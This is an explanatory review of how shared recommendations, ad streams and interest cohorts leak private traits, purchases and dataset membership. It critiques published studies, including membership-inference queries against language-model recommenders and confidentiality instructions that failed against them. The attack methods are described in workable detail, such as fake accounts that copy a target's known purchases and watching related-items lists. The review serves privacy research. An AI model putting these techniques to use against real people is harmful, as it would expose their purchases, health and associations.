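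Chen and colleagues ran the last stage with and without extra instructions about Australian culture. The table gives the better result for each trait and compares it with always guessing the most common answer, either in national data (mostly from the census) or among the volunteers.

| Trait | Language model | Most common answer nationally | Most common answer among volunteers | Gain over volunteers' most common answer |
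|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age bracket | 41.2% | 20.8% | 20.8% | 20 points |
| Gender | 76.4% | 36.5% | 63.5% | 13 points |
| Employment | 62.5% | 56.7% | 56.7% | 6 points |
| Party | 41.6% | 3.1% | 37.1% | 4 points |
| Education | 44.9% | 21.8% | 42.0% | 3 points |
| Income bracket | 9.1% | 9.3% | 16.5% | −7 points |

### Choosing the right baseline

Chen and colleagues compared the model with guesses based on national figures, which makes some results look much stronger than they are because the volunteers were not typical Australians. Women outnumber men in the census, but 63.5% of the volunteers who gave their gender as male or female were men, so always guessing "woman" was right for only 36.5% of them. The mismatch is larger for party preference. The guess based on national figures was the Liberal–National Coalition, which only 28 of the 891 volunteers supported. Chen and colleagues describe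 the model's party results as "dramatically better" than the baselines, but always guessing Labor would have been right 37.1% of the time.

The volunteers' majority baseline is the right comparison for measuring what the advertisements add, because an attacker who knows the make-up of the group can reach it without seeing any advertisements. A real attacker, though, might not know that most of the volunteers were men or that so few supported the Coalition. Compared with the majority baseline, the advertisements revealed a lot about age and gender, a little about party and employment, and perhaps nothing about education, where chance could explain the three-point gain. For income, the model did worse than always guessing the volunteers' most common bracket, $104,000 to $155,999. But its guesses missed by 2.73 brackets on average, while the census guess missed by 3.07, so the advertisements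 may reveal a little about income.

Accuracy can also hide a leak, because a model that doesn't know most of the group are men will guess "woman" too often and lose points for it. Another measure, the *F1 score*, allows a test that doesn't depend on the make-up of the group. For each possible answer, it combines precision (the share of those guesses that were right) with recall (the share of the people with that trait whom the guesser found):

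F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The *macro F1* is the average of the F1 scores for all the possible answers. If someone's guesses are unrelated to the truth, their precision for an answer is p, the share of people for whom it is correct, and their recall is q, how often they give that answer. The F1 for the answer is 2pq/(p+q), which is never more than (p+q)/2. Across all the answers, the p's add up to 1 and so do the q's, so the F1 scores add up to at most 1. With k possible answers, an uninformed guesser's macro F1 therefore can't exceed 1/k, apart from luck. That limit is 50% for two answers and 20% for five.

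The model's macro F1 was 76.4% for gender (limit 50%), 34.6% for age (limit 14.3%), and 25.8% for party (limit 20%). Employment and education had three possible answers each at this stage, and the model scored 35.6% and 34.4%, barely above the limit of 33.3%. Its score for income was below the limit. A score below the limit doesn't prove that nothing leaked, but these results agree with the comparison in the table.

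If the accuracy and F1 scores for gender are both right, nearly all the model's errors were men it classified as women. Its prediction of "man" would then be almost always correct, while its prediction of "woman" would be correct only about six times in ten. The 13-point gain in accuracy understates how much the model could reveal about people it classified as men.

### One session or a whole history

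A single session, with about seven advertisements, revealed much less. The model guessed gender correctly in 59.1% of sessions, which is lower than the 63.5% it could have reached by always guessing "man". The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first counts heavy Facebook users many times and the second counts everyone once. But the advertisements in a session do reveal something about gender, because the model's macro F1 was 58.9%, and guessing without any information can't score above 50%, whatever the mix of men and women.

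For the other traits, the evidence from single sessions is very weak. The macro F1 for age was 15.6%, just over the limit of 14.3%, and for party it was 21.0%, against a limit of 20%. Chen and colleagues argue that wrong guesses about age were still informative because they were usually close, missing by 1.64 brackets on average compared with 2.29 for random guesses. Random guessing is again the wrong comparison, because always guessing the middle bracket, 45 to 54, would have missed by 1.63 brackets on average if each volunteer counted once. With a person's whole history, the model did improve on this, missing by only 0.85 brackets.

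Shuffling the advertisements within a session made almost no difference. In the version without the extra instructions, shuffling a person's sessions before the final stage reduced accuracy only from 74.9% to 70.4% for gender and from 41.2% to 38.0% for age. A sharing tool that removed dates and times from a collection of advertisements would therefore provide only slight protection.

A better model can infer more from the same advertisements. Chen and colleagues chose 100 sessions that matched the make-up of the volunteers and gave them to several newer models and to six people.

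| | Gender | Education | Employment | Party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 47% | 51% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | 76% | 46% | 51% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75% | 51% | 53% | 31% |
| Six people, average | 74% | 34% | 38% | 25% |
| Most common answer among volunteers | about 64% | about 42% | about 42% | about 37% |

With only 100 sessions, chance could shift any of these figures by several points. Still, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro guessed gender from one session about as well as Gemini 2.0 Flash did from a person's whole history. A company that kept a record of the advertisements someone saw could therefore learn more from it as models improved. For party preference, no model did better than always guessing Labor. Employing people to make the guesses cost 223 times as much as using Gemini 2.0 Flash and took 52 times as long.

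### Why age and gender got through

Facebook asks new members for their date of birth and gender, and advertisers can choose their audience by both. The advertisements a person sees may therefore reveal these two profile fields. Facebook has no field for income, which the model predicted worst. Party preference falls somewhere in between. In 2022 Meta, Facebook's owner, removed options for targeting people by sensitive categories such as political beliefs, health causes, religious practices and sexual orientation. Advertisements can still differ between groups, because Facebook's system learns which people respond to which advertisements. Chen and colleagues cite audits that found such differences even when advertisers chose neutral settings. In their own data, people from poorer groups saw more gambling advertisements.

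The footnote's description of advertisements as a filter was partly right, since they revealed some of the most basic facts about people but little about income. Chen and colleagues didn't test health, religion or sexual orientation, however, which many people would most want to hide. Like the grocer's recommendation of lactase tablets to only ten customers, an advertisement for a clinic could expose a few people while barely changing an average over 891 volunteers. The volunteers were also Australians who used Facebook on a computer, and people who mostly use phones may see different advertisements.

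### Traits from twenty films

An online shop or film site usually chooses recommendations to match a person's tastes, and no advertiser has picked the audience by age or gender. Zhang and Liu tested whether such lists still reveal traits. They trained a recommender on the film ratings in MovieLens, took the top 20 recommendations for each person, and trained classifiers to guess gender, age and occupation. They considered four kinds of attacker, all of whom know the traits of some other users:

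- A curious user of the site has only the lists.
- An insider at the site also has the numbers that the recommender uses internally to represent each film.
- An outside researcher looks up the films' titles, and uses the language model BERT to turn them into numbers that capture their meaning.
- A better-equipped researcher also has some other users' viewing histories.

For the last two, Zhang and Liu designed an attack called RAPI. The attacker first builds an imitation of the site's recommender. Zhang and Liu tried three standard designs and kept matrix factorisation, whose lists matched the real ones best, with about 62% of the top 20 films in common. The attacker then extends each person's list from 20 films to 50 by adding similar ones. Finally, a classifier learns how much weight to give each film on the list and predicts the trait.

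The table shows the best accuracy for each attacker. Age has seven brackets and occupation has 21 categories.

| Attacker | Gender | Age | Occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists only | 71.0% | 35.0% | 12.8% |
| Insider | 73.8% | 37.3% | 16.7% |
| Researcher with titles | 73.9% | 41.2% | 16.7% |
| Researcher with titles and histories | 76.4% | 46.5% | 21.4% |
| Always guessing the most common answer | about 72% | about 35% | about 13% |

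Zhang and Liu do not compare their results with the last row, which gives the shares of men, people aged 25 to 34 and students in the dataset. The attacker who had only the lists did no better than someone who ignored them. The strongest attacker did better than that by about four percentage points for gender, twelve for age and nine for occupation.

The strongest attacker's 76.4% accuracy assumes that 90% of the other users had shared their viewing histories and 90% had revealed their gender. When both shares were 10%, accuracy was 75.2% for gender, 37.1% for age and 15.4% for occupation, which is two or three points above the majority baseline. A takeout company that received grocery recommendations would most resemble the researcher with titles, because it would know what the products were and could ask some of its customers about themselves.

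Music lists gave a similar result. For 844 users of the music site Last.fm, an attacker with only the lists guessed gender correctly 56.8% of the time, while the strongest attacker did so 64.8% of the time. Always guessing the most common gender would be right about 58% of the time, judging by a similar sample from the same site.

As with single Facebook sessions, a small leak may not show up in the accuracy figures. Zhang and Liu report an F1 score of 64% for gender from the MovieLens lists alone. If this is the macro F1, guessing without the lists would score at most 50%, so the lists did reveal something. Combined with the accuracy, the score would then mean that the attacker correctly identified about four in five of the men and about half of the women. Guessing "man" every time would be right slightly more often but would identify none of the women.

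### A weaker result from longer lists

Slokom, Özgöbek and Larson (2022), in *Gender In Gender Out*, ran a similar test with lists of 50 items and no inside information. Their logistic regression predicted gender with a macro F1 of 49.6% on 5,755 MovieLens users, compared with 41.9% for always guessing the most common gender. They concluded that the lists contain a weak but consistent signal about users.

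For gender, beating the most common answer isn't evidence of a real signal. Always giving that answer scores badly on macro F1 because it never identifies anyone in the smaller group. Guessing "man" at random 72% of the time would score 50%, slightly better than the classifier. The classifier also scored just under 50% on a smaller MovieLens dataset and on Last.fm. The signal may be real for age and occupation, where Slokom and colleagues also found that the classifier beat the most common answer, but the scores are low. For occupation, the classifier scored 8.9%, against 2.8% for the most common answer.

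They also trained the recommender again with each person's gender included in its data. This made gender only slightly easier to guess from the lists on two of the datasets, which suggests that lists don't simply pass on whatever a service knows. The macro F1 rose from 49.6% to 50.2% on the larger MovieLens dataset and from 49.4% to 50.8% on Last.fm. The biggest rise was on the smaller MovieLens dataset, from 48.6% to 53.5%, but that dataset had only 845 users and the results varied by up to 3.3 points between parts of the data. Including gender didn't reliably improve the recommendations either. Gender adds little to what a film recommender can learn from someone's ratings, so training is unlikely to make its lists depend much on gender.

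Zhang and Liu's attacker may have done better because it used a neural network or because the two recommenders were different. A failed attack shows only that one classifier couldn't infer the trait.

### The missing comparison with raw data

To test whether recommendations reveal less than raw data, an attacker would have to guess the same trait about the same people twice, once from their history and once from their recommendations. No published study seems to have done this. Existing studies each cover part of the comparison, with different people and different attackers.

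Attacks on film ratings suggest that raw data reveal more than recommendations do. *Recommending with an Agenda* (Weinsberg et al., 2013) inferred people's gender from their ratings with close to 80% accuracy. If 72% of those people were men, as in MovieLens, the ratings added about eight percentage points over always guessing "man", twice what the strongest attacker gained from the recommendation lists.

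Roy, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look on Gender Stereotypes in Movie Recommender Systems*, studied why ratings reveal gender. They surveyed 630 people about which genres they associated with men and women, starting from the idea that women prefer romance, drama and family films and men prefer genres such as action, horror and war. They then counted how many films from each group of genres each MovieLens user had rated. Classifiers guessed gender better from the ratings and these two counts than from the ratings alone. A recommender that suggests more war films to someone who watches them will tend to preserve this pattern, so an attacker could make the same counts from a list of recommendations.

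Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *RAID*, offer a closer comparison. They tried to guess gender from the numbers that a recommender computes from each user's history and stores, which are already one step removed from the raw data. They used the same MovieLens dataset as Zhang and Liu and, in one test, the same recommender design, LightGCN. They report *balanced accuracy*, the average of the success rates for men and for women, which is 50% for random guessing. The stored numbers gave 70.2% with LightGCN and about 75% with two other designs. If Zhang and Liu's F1 is the macro F1, the balanced accuracy from their lists alone was about 64%. This suggests that a list of 20 films reveals less than the stored numbers, but still a good part of what they reveal.

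In *Privacy-Aware Recommendation with Private-Attribute Protection using Adversarial Learning* (2019), Beigi, Mosallanezhad and colleagues had data on both the films that 943 MovieLens users had rated and the films the system recommended to them. But they gave the attacker both as a single list for each user, so their results can't show which part revealed users' traits. Slokom and colleagues point out that a 2021 study also combined recommendation lists with users' original profiles.

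The gap between what raw data and recommendations reveal may be widest for politics. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) found that language models can reliably infer people's political alignment from what they write, even when they aren't discussing politics. Combining guesses from many of a person's posts improved the results substantially. In the Facebook study, combining a person's sessions only raised accuracy for party from 35.1% to 41.6%, compared with 37.1% for always guessing Labor. But the two studies covered different people and used different political categories, and posts are not the kind of raw data a shop holds.

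The missing experiment would be easy to run, because the MovieLens data are public and include gender, age and occupation. A researcher could train the same attacker on the films a person rated, on the films a recommender suggested, and on both together. The third run would show whether recommendations reveal anything more to a recipient who already has the person's ratings. Each result would need a majority baseline and a macro F1 or balanced accuracy. It would also help to repeat the test with equal numbers of rated and recommended films, because the average person in the larger dataset rated over 160 films and a recommendation list may contain only 20.

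## How recommendations expose other people whose data the system uses

Running the same attack on a person's ratings and on the recommendations made from them would show how much that person reveals by sharing the recommendations. It would not measure what those recommendations reveal about the other customers whose records the recommender also uses, and who haven't agreed to share anything.

### Whose raw data?

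Suppose Ana shares her grocery recommendations with the takeout company, and Ben shops at the same grocer. Let S be a private fact about Ben, X Ana's purchases, Y her recommendations, and Z everyone else's purchases, including Ben's. If Ana and Ben are strangers, I(S;X) is 0, so Ana could hand over every receipt without revealing anything about Ben. Her recommendations, as in the example of the expectant couple, can reveal at most I(S;X,Z), and Z includes everything Ben has bought. So the claim that recommendations reveal no more than the raw data is true for Ben only if "the raw data" means the grocer's whole database.

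On average, one list can't reveal much about each customer. If the customers' records are independent of one another, and Z₁ to Zₙ are the records of customers 1 to n, then

I(Z₁;Y) + I(Z₂;Y) + … + I(Zₙ;Y) ≤ H(Y)

A ranked list of ten products from a range of 10,000 has an entropy of at most about 133 bits, which averages about 0.0001 bits per customer if there are a million customers. But the average can be this small even when the list leaks something serious about a few people, as in the example of the lactase tablets. An attacker can also collect many lists, watch how they change, and focus on one person they already know something about.

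Changes in a person's recommendations are especially revealing about other people. If Ana buys nothing for a week and her list still changes, the cause must be other people's purchases or something unrelated to purchases, such as a promotion or a random choice.

### Watching related-items lists

In *You Might Also Like* (2011), Calandrino, Kilzer and colleagues used changes in recommendations to work out what individual people had bought. They mostly watched public lists, such as Amazon's "Customers who bought this item also bought". These lists are based on a similarity score for each pair of items, which rises when the same person buys both. A blog post by the same researchers, also titled *You Might Also Like* and published by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, gives the example of a Mozart fan who listens to a Justin Bieber song. This slightly raises the similarity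 score between Bieber and Mozart, and the song may climb the lists shown beside Mozart recordings.

The attacker first needs to know some of the target's purchases. Reviews are an easy source, especially on sites that mark verified buyers, and people also mention books and music on social media or in conversation. The attacker then regularly saves the related-items list of each known item and looks for other items that join or move up these lists. A move up one list could come from a purchase by anyone who owns that list's item. But if the same item moves up many of the lists at about the same time, someone who owns all the known items has probably just bought it, and the attacker concludes that it was the target.

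Suppose a bookshop has 1,000 customers, and the attacker knows that Ben owns three unusual books. The shop publishes the covariance of each pair of books, which measures how much more often people own both than they would by chance:

covariance = (share of customers who own both) − (share who own the first) × (share who own the second)

Twenty customers own a guide to living with epilepsy, and none of them owns any of Ben's three books. The table shows, in millionths, how the guide's covariance with each of those books changes after one more sale.

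| Ben's book | Customers who own it | Before the sale | If Ben buys the guide | If someone with none of the three books buys it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beekeeping manual | 10 | −200 | +790 | −210 |
| History of Byzantine coins | 8 | −160 | +832 | −168 |
| Finnish grammar | 5 | −100 | +895 | −105 |

If a share p of the n customers own the known book, each sale of the guide changes the covariance between the two books by (1 − p)/n when the buyer owns the known book and by −p/n otherwise. A buyer who owned only the beekeeping manual would therefore raise the guide's covariance with the manual and slightly lower the other two. All three can rise together only if the buyer owns all three books or if several people buy the guide between updates.

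Ben is almost certainly the only customer with all three books. If purchases were independent, the expected number of such customers would be 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.008 × 0.005, or 0.0004. If instead 30% of customers owned each of the known books, about 27 would own all three, and any of them could have caused the same rises.

On real sites, many people buy things between updates, and some sites update different scores on different days, so Calandrino and colleagues didn't require similarity to rise for every known item. When a site published covariances, they checked which known items the published figures already reflected. They inferred a purchase if the share of those items that had become more similar to the new item passed a threshold. Raising the threshold produces fewer inferences, with fewer mistakes among them.

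### How well it worked

| Where | Whom they tested | What the attacker knew | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunch, a recommendation site | 5 volunteers | 15 answers each to personal questions | A third of the secret answers, with no errors |
| LibraryThing, a book catalogue | 3 very active users | 200 books each | 58 inferences per user at 50% accuracy, or 6 at 90% |
| Last.fm | 9 users | The 500 tracks each had played most | For one user, 27 correct inferences at 51% accuracy, or 7 at 70% |
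| A simulated recommender with Netflix ratings | About 1,570 users | A random half of each user's ratings | 4.5% of a month's ratings at 90% accuracy |

Hunch asked people multiple-choice questions about themselves and published the covariance between every pair of possible answers. Five volunteers each answered 20 questions, and the attacker had to infer five of each person's answers. There were only 25 secret answers in total, so the attacker's perfect accuracy on a third of them covers about eight answers.

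In a larger test, with eight simulated users, Calandrino and colleagues compared their attack with a baseline program that predicted the secret answers from the known ones, using the usual patterns in other people's answers. Both had the same published statistics. The attack got 73.75% of the 80 answers right, and the program got 33.75%. The experiments that guessed people's clicks from news stories had no such baseline.

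The attack made many wrong inferences on LibraryThing when the threshold was low. Public libraries have accounts there with thousands of books, and if a library owns all of the target's known books, its new purchases look like the target's. Last.fm was harder to attack because it updated its lists only once during the six-month experiment, after about four months. Any change caused by one listener was mixed with changes caused by millions of others, and the site had also altered its recommender.

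The Netflix figure comes from conditions that favoured the attacker. Calandrino and colleagues took a random 10,000 of the 460,000 people in a public set of film ratings and tested their attack on those with at least 100 known ratings. These people rated about 1,510 films in the month of the test, so 4.5% is about 68 films. With all 460,000 people in the system, most pairs of films would have had dozens of simultaneous ratings on any day, making accurate inference very difficult. However, the researchers excluded days when someone rated more than five films, because guessing popular titles would have been too easy.

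The researchers had no Amazon purchase records to check their inferences against. They monitored 999 prolific reviewers for a month and made 290,182 inferences, of which 787 had support from at least five known items. They could confirm an inference only when the customer later reviewed the item. In one case, a film with a gay theme appeared on the related-items lists of five items that a customer had already reviewed, and its sales rank jumped at about the same time. The customer reviewed the film within a month. Three such cases show that the attack can work on a very large site, but not how often it does.

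A wrong inference can still hurt someone. Calandrino and colleagues point out that an insurer may act on a risk without being sure of it, and that a prejudiced employer may not care about proof. A 50% chance that someone has bought a book about a serious illness may be enough for either to act.

### Why obscure items leak most

The simulated Netflix recommender scored each pair of films by cosine similarity, the method in Amazon's original published description of its recommender. When the data record only whether someone has an item, the cosine is

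similarity = (people who have both items) / √(people who have the first × people who have the second)

The table shows what happens when one more person who has the known film watches the new one.

| | People with the known film | People with the new film | People with both | Similarity before | Similarity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two popular films | 4,000 | 5,000 | 500 | 0.1118 | 0.1120 |
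| Two obscure films | 4 | 9 | 1 | 0.167 | 0.316 |

One viewer almost doubles the similarity score of the obscure films but barely changes that of the popular ones. Obscure items also tend to appear near the bottom of long related-items lists, where small score changes reorder the items. A single purchase is unlikely to change the top few.

An obscure known item also helps the attacker, because few other people could have caused a change in its list. People whose interests cross several genres are more exposed for the same reason. Many customers own two seasons of the same television series, but few own both a beekeeping manual and a Finnish grammar.

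An attack that infers a person's purchases from recommendations works best when that person does something unusual, whereas an ordinary recommender is good at guessing what people with common tastes will do. At least half of the films the attack inferred would not have been among an ordinary predictor's top 1,000 for that person. The attack also gives an approximate date for each purchase. A purchase that doesn't fit someone's usual habits may be the one they most want to hide, such as a first book about divorce or a new illness.

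### Fake accounts that copy the target

Calandrino and colleagues also describe an active attack on recommenders that base their suggestions on a customer's k nearest neighbours. The attack can recover purchases made before the attacker took an interest in the target.

Suppose a site bases each account's recommendations on the five most similar accounts (k = 5), and an attacker knows eight of Ben's purchases. The attacker opens five accounts and gives each of them those eight items. The five closest matches to any of these accounts are then the other four fakes and Ben. The fakes have no other items, so if the site recommends a ninth item to one of them, it must come from Ben's history. Unlike the attack that made a bus line look similar to a hospital, this one reveals the purchase in the attacker's own recommendations, so Ben never has to share his.

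Calandrino and colleagues estimate that on a site with hundreds of thousands of users, an attacker who knows eight items in a person's history can find others by copying those eight into fake accounts and checking what the site recommends to them. Eight are enough because hardly any two people have the same eight. Creating the fake histories is free if the site bases recommendations on ratings, but costs money if it counts only purchases. The attacker can also reuse the accounts if the site lets people change their ratings or exclude past purchases from their recommendations, as Netflix and Amazon did. Calandrino and colleagues didn't test this attack on a real site, and it depends on a simple recommender that compares each user with a small number of similar users, called neighbours. With 200 neighbours, the attacker would need about 200 accounts, which a site would be more likely to notice.

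### How much of this applies today

The experiments are about fifteen years old, and their accuracy figures don't carry over to today's largest services. Calandrino and colleagues got their strongest results on smaller or newer sites and concluded that customers of larger ones are generally safer. Many large services also now rank items with neural networks that learn from everyone's behaviour together. In these networks, a purchase slightly changes many shared numbers instead of the score of one pair of items, so an attacker couldn't simply reuse the method.

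The risk remains for a small shop or specialist site that often recalculates its related-items lists, particularly if the lists are long and a program can download them. On Hunch, the attack needed 500 to 2,500 requests a day for each target, within the site's limit of 5,000. Content-based filtering avoids the problem because it doesn't use data about what other people buy.

Sharing recommendations could give attackers a new source of data. If thousands of people sent the takeout company fresh grocery recommendations every day, it could try to infer what Ben had bought by looking for products that suddenly rose on the lists of people with similar tastes. This would be less precise than watching related-items lists, because the company wouldn't know exactly what those people had bought, and no published experiment seems to have tried it. But the blog post from Princeton CITP warns that any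 feature that adapts to people's private actions may reveal them, and a daily feed of recommendations adapts in this way.

### Telling whether someone's data was used

Membership inference is a method for determining only whether a recommender used a particular person's data. That fact can itself be sensitive, for example if the service is for people with a particular illness. People could also use the method to check whether a company had trained on their data without permission.

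*Membership Inference Attacks Against Recommender Systems* (2021) presented the first attack on recommenders that tries to infer whether the system used a particular person's data. The attacker sees the target's recommendations and knows the target's history, perhaps from another site. A recommender that used the history should suggest similar items, so the attack measures how much the recommendations differ from the history.

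An attacker can use a target's recommendations to infer whether the recommender had the target's data. The attacker collects ratings that cover all of the site's items and uses matrix factorisation to give each item a list of numbers. Suppose there are only two numbers, for comedy and horror. The average film in the target's history is (0.9, 0.1) and the average recommended film is (0.8, 0.2), so the difference is (0.1, −0.1). If the recommender had suggested bestsellers averaging (0.5, 0.5), the difference would be (0.4, −0.4). The smaller difference suggests that the recommender had the target's data.

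The attacker trains a small neural network to distinguish people whose data a recommender used from people whose data it didn't. Training requires examples of both groups, which the real service won't supply, so the attacker builds an imitation, called a *shadow recommender*, and trains it on some people's data while leaving others out.

The paper reports AUC, the probability that the attack gives a higher score to a randomly chosen member (someone whose data the recommender used) than to a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. The table shows the results when the attacker knew the recommender's method and had similar data to build the imitation.

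| Recommender | Amazon music | Last.fm | MovieLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item-based collaborative filtering | 0.926 | 0.939 | 0.998 |
| Latent factor model, similar to matrix factorisation | 0.775 | 0.777 | 0.871 |
| Neural collaborative filtering | 0.987 | 0.916 | 0.998 |

If the attacker had similar data but used the wrong method, the AUC ranged from 0.494 to 0.976 and averaged 0.76. When the imitation used a different dataset from the target, the AUC averaged only 0.54 across 54 combinations, and only two results were above 0.7. An attacker who knew little about the service would therefore usually have done only slightly better than guessing. These figures don't support the paper's description of performance as still strong in most cases when both the data and the method could be wrong.

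The experiment also made the attacker's task easier than it might be in practice. Members received personal recommendations and every non-member received the most popular items, so the attack only had to tell a personal list from a list of popular items. The result shows that a list can reveal whether a service has data about someone, but a takeout company that asks a customer for their grocery recommendations already knows that the customer shops at the grocer. The finding matters more when the list has no name on it or comes from a service that customers would rather not admit to using.

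In their survey, He and colleagues note that recommendations can resemble someone's history even if the recommender never trained on it. Two people with similar tastes may receive similar lists even though only one was in the training data. He and colleagues also report that lists of ten or fewer items often give only a weak signal of whether someone's data was used in training, which would help protect someone who shared only a short list.

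### When strangers get personal recommendations too

Some services choose items for new customers by age, gender or occupation. On such a *hybrid* system, non-members no longer receive a list of bestsellers, and the 2021 attack loses its main clue. Chi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Recommendation Based Membership Inference Attack Against Hybrid-Based Recommender Systems*, found a replacement. The attacker asks the system for two lists, one using the target's history and personal details and another using only the personal details. The second, called the *reference recommendation*, shows what the system would suggest to a stranger of the same age, gender and occupation. The attacker then calculates

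ρ = (distance from the target's list to their history) / (distance from the target's list to the reference list)

If ρ is below 1, the target's list is closer to their history than to the stranger's list, and the attacker decides that the system used the target's data. In the comedy and horror example, suppose the target's history averages (0.9, 0.1) and the stranger's list averages (0.5, 0.5). If the target's list averages (0.8, 0.2), it is 0.14 from the history and 0.42 from the stranger's list, so ρ is about 0.33 and the attacker decides that the system used the target's data. If it averages (0.6, 0.4), the distances are reversed and ρ is 3.

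Chi and colleagues tested the attack on two hybrid recommenders, DropoutNet and Heater, with two sizes of the MovieLens dataset. The last two columns of the table show how many members each attack found when it wrongly flagged 1% of non-members.

| Recommender and number of ratings | Accuracy, new attack | Accuracy, 2021 attack | Members found, new attack | Members found, 2021 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
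| DropoutNet, 1 million | 93.4% | 50.0% | 99.8% | 24.6% |
| DropoutNet, 100,000 | 91.0% | 50.8% | 68.9% | 21.3% |
| Heater, 1 million | 83.8% | 55.4% | 97.8% | 25.1% |
| Heater, 100,000 | 75.2% | 49.2% | 56.1% | 3.2% |

Chi and colleagues say that the older attacks were almost equal to random guessing. The last column suggests otherwise for three of the four tests, since guessing would find only 1% of members. The older attack seems to have produced some useful information but used the wrong cutoff for deciding who was a member. It was also tested under hard conditions, because its shadow recommender used a dataset from a recruitment competition and a different method from the target's.

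The new attack doesn't need a shadow recommender or knowledge of how the service works. The attacker needs the target's history and personal details, the list of recommendations the service makes for them, and ratings that cover all the service's items. They could get the reference list by opening a new account with the same personal details. Since the attacker already knows what the target watched, they learn only whether the service used that information.

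Adding noise to members' histories, which was meant to provide differential privacy, weakened the attack on DropoutNet with 100,000 ratings. The two milder noise levels reduced the attack's accuracy from 91% to about 80% and 78%, and the strongest reduced it to 51%, roughly chance. Chi and colleagues didn't report how the noise affected the recommendations.

### Other customers' histories in a prompt

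The attacks on film and music recommenders detect small statistical traces of someone's data, but some recommenders built on language models put other customers' records directly into the model's instructions. For example, the instructions may include a list of films that one user watched and ten others that the user should receive, so that the model can follow the pattern. This technique, called *in-context learning*, takes less computation than retraining the model, but it puts a stranger's raw data in the model's input whenever anyone else asks for a recommendation.

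He, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on In-Context Learning Recommendation*, tried to find out whose records were in these instructions, using data on films, books and beauty products. The attacker could only send text to the recommender and read its replies. Some of their attacks were very simple:

- Ask the model whether it has seen a particular user, or that user watching a particular film.
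- Offer the model a real user's record and an invented one, and ask which it has seen.
- Count how many irrelevant items the model recommends, on the theory that it would make more mistakes for people it hasn't seen.
- Give the model an altered version of the user's history and see whether its recommendations change. If the original is already in the instructions, they should change less.

The first two attacks mostly scored above 95% on three of the language models and all the datasets, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100% is perfect. That means they were right more than 97% of the time. The altered-history attack scored around 60%, or about 80% accuracy. Counting irrelevant items didn't work, because the models had enough general knowledge of films and books to recommend relevant items to anyone.

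Later tests used larger models, including Llama 4 and a version of OpenAI's GPT-OSS with 120 billion parameters. Instructing the model to keep the examples confidential almost completely stopped the direct question from working. The instruction was much less effective against the altered history, and against an attack that counts how many items the model has memorised from the instructions. A filter that checked the model's answers before sending them helped in some cases, mainly with beauty products. The newer models also seemed more vulnerable than older ones. He and colleagues checked whether the models might have memorised the public datasets during their original training. When they showed a model all but the last item in someone's history, it named the missing item at most 0.22% of the time, so memorisation during training can't explain much of the result.

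The harm depends on what the attacker already knows. An attacker who must supply a person's whole history to test whether it is in the instructions learns only that the service used it. Asking whether a named user watched a particular film is more harmful because a "yes" reveals something new. But this works only if the service includes users' names or account numbers in its examples, which it has little reason to do. The experiments also put at most ten people's histories in the instructions at a time, so most customers would not be exposed in any one conversation.

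Newer designs could extend the problem beyond fixed examples. A survey by He and colleagues discusses recommenders that look up stored records and add them to the model's instructions when someone makes a request. If the system uses the same records, or summaries of them, for different customers, one person's behaviour may affect what the system tells another. Deleting the original record might not help if a summary of it remains.

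### Links between people and between services

A company that received lists from many people could also look for relationships among them. The survey describes an attack on social networks that compares two people's recommendations to infer whether they are friends. Friends' lists tend to be more alike than strangers' lists because friends tend to have similar interests and because these networks also use friendships to choose recommendations. The attacker trains a model on another social network where friendships are public, then judges pairs of people from their lists alone. Two people may each have agreed to share their own recommendations without agreeing to reveal that they know each other. The attack can mistake strangers with the same tastes for friends.

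Another attack in the survey targets recommenders that transfer information about people's tastes from one service to another, as the takeout company would do with grocery data. The attacker uses a person's recommendations from the receiving service, and some of their behaviour there, to infer whether their data was in either system. An outsider might then learn something about who had shopped at the grocer from the takeout company's suggestions. According to He and colleagues, the success of such attacks may depend on how many customers the services share and how closely the system aligns the two sets of data.

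One customer's privacy can also depend on what other customers do with their own records. The survey reports an experiment in which some people became easier to detect in a recommender's training data after the most easily detected people were removed from it. He and colleagues treat the reason as an open question, but the bookshop example suggests one way it could happen. If Ben and one other customer owned the same three unusual books, an attacker who saw a new title climb on all three lists couldn't tell which customer had bought it. If the other customer had the shop delete their records, the next such climb would point to Ben.

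## Browser interest topics, embeddings and model updates shared in place of raw records

Google tried a similar idea in its Chrome browser, on a far larger scale than any scheme for sharing shopping recommendations. Advertising companies have long tracked people with *third-party cookies*. A company whose code runs on many sites stores an identifier in a visitor's browser and reads it back on each of those sites, building a history of the person's visits. In 2019 Google launched the Privacy Sandbox to replace these cookies. In two of its designs, the browser kept the history and gave advertisers only a summary of the person's interests.

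### A group number that changed every week

Federated Learning of Cohorts (FLoC) told sites which group, or cohort, of people with similar recent browsing a person belonged to. *Privacy Limitations of Interest-based Advertising on The Web* (Berke and Calacci, 2022) describes the calculation. The browser used a method called SimHash to turn the set of sites a person had visited in the past seven days into a string of bits. SimHash gives each site its own fixed row of pseudo-random numbers. The browser added up the rows for all the visited sites, column by column, and wrote a 1 for each positive total and a 0 otherwise. People who visited mostly the same sites therefore got mostly the same bits. A central server sorted these strings into cohorts of at least 2,000 people.

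Google's 2021 trial produced 33,872 cohorts. Google blocked about 2.3% of them because their members visited a sensitive category of site, such as medical or religious sites, much more often than other people did.

In any one week, a person shared a cohort with at least 1,999 others. But the cohort could change each week, and every site received the same cohort number for that person. With 33,872 cohorts, there are about 1.1 billion possible two-week sequences. An advertising company could store the numbers it received on each site, without using third-party cookies, and recognise a person by the sequence.

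Berke and Calacci tested whether the sequence of cohorts a person is assigned to each week could identify them, using a year of browsing records from over 90,000 devices in the United States. They cut the records into 305,312 four-week samples, treated each as a separate person, and grouped them into about 100 cohorts a week. More than half of the cohort sequences were unique after three weeks, and 95% were unique after four. Many sequences would be unique even if people moved between cohorts at random. With 100 cohorts there are a million possible three-week sequences, so about 74% of 305,312 random ones would be unique. The risk also grows with the number of users, because cohorts have a fixed minimum size and more people can therefore form more cohorts.

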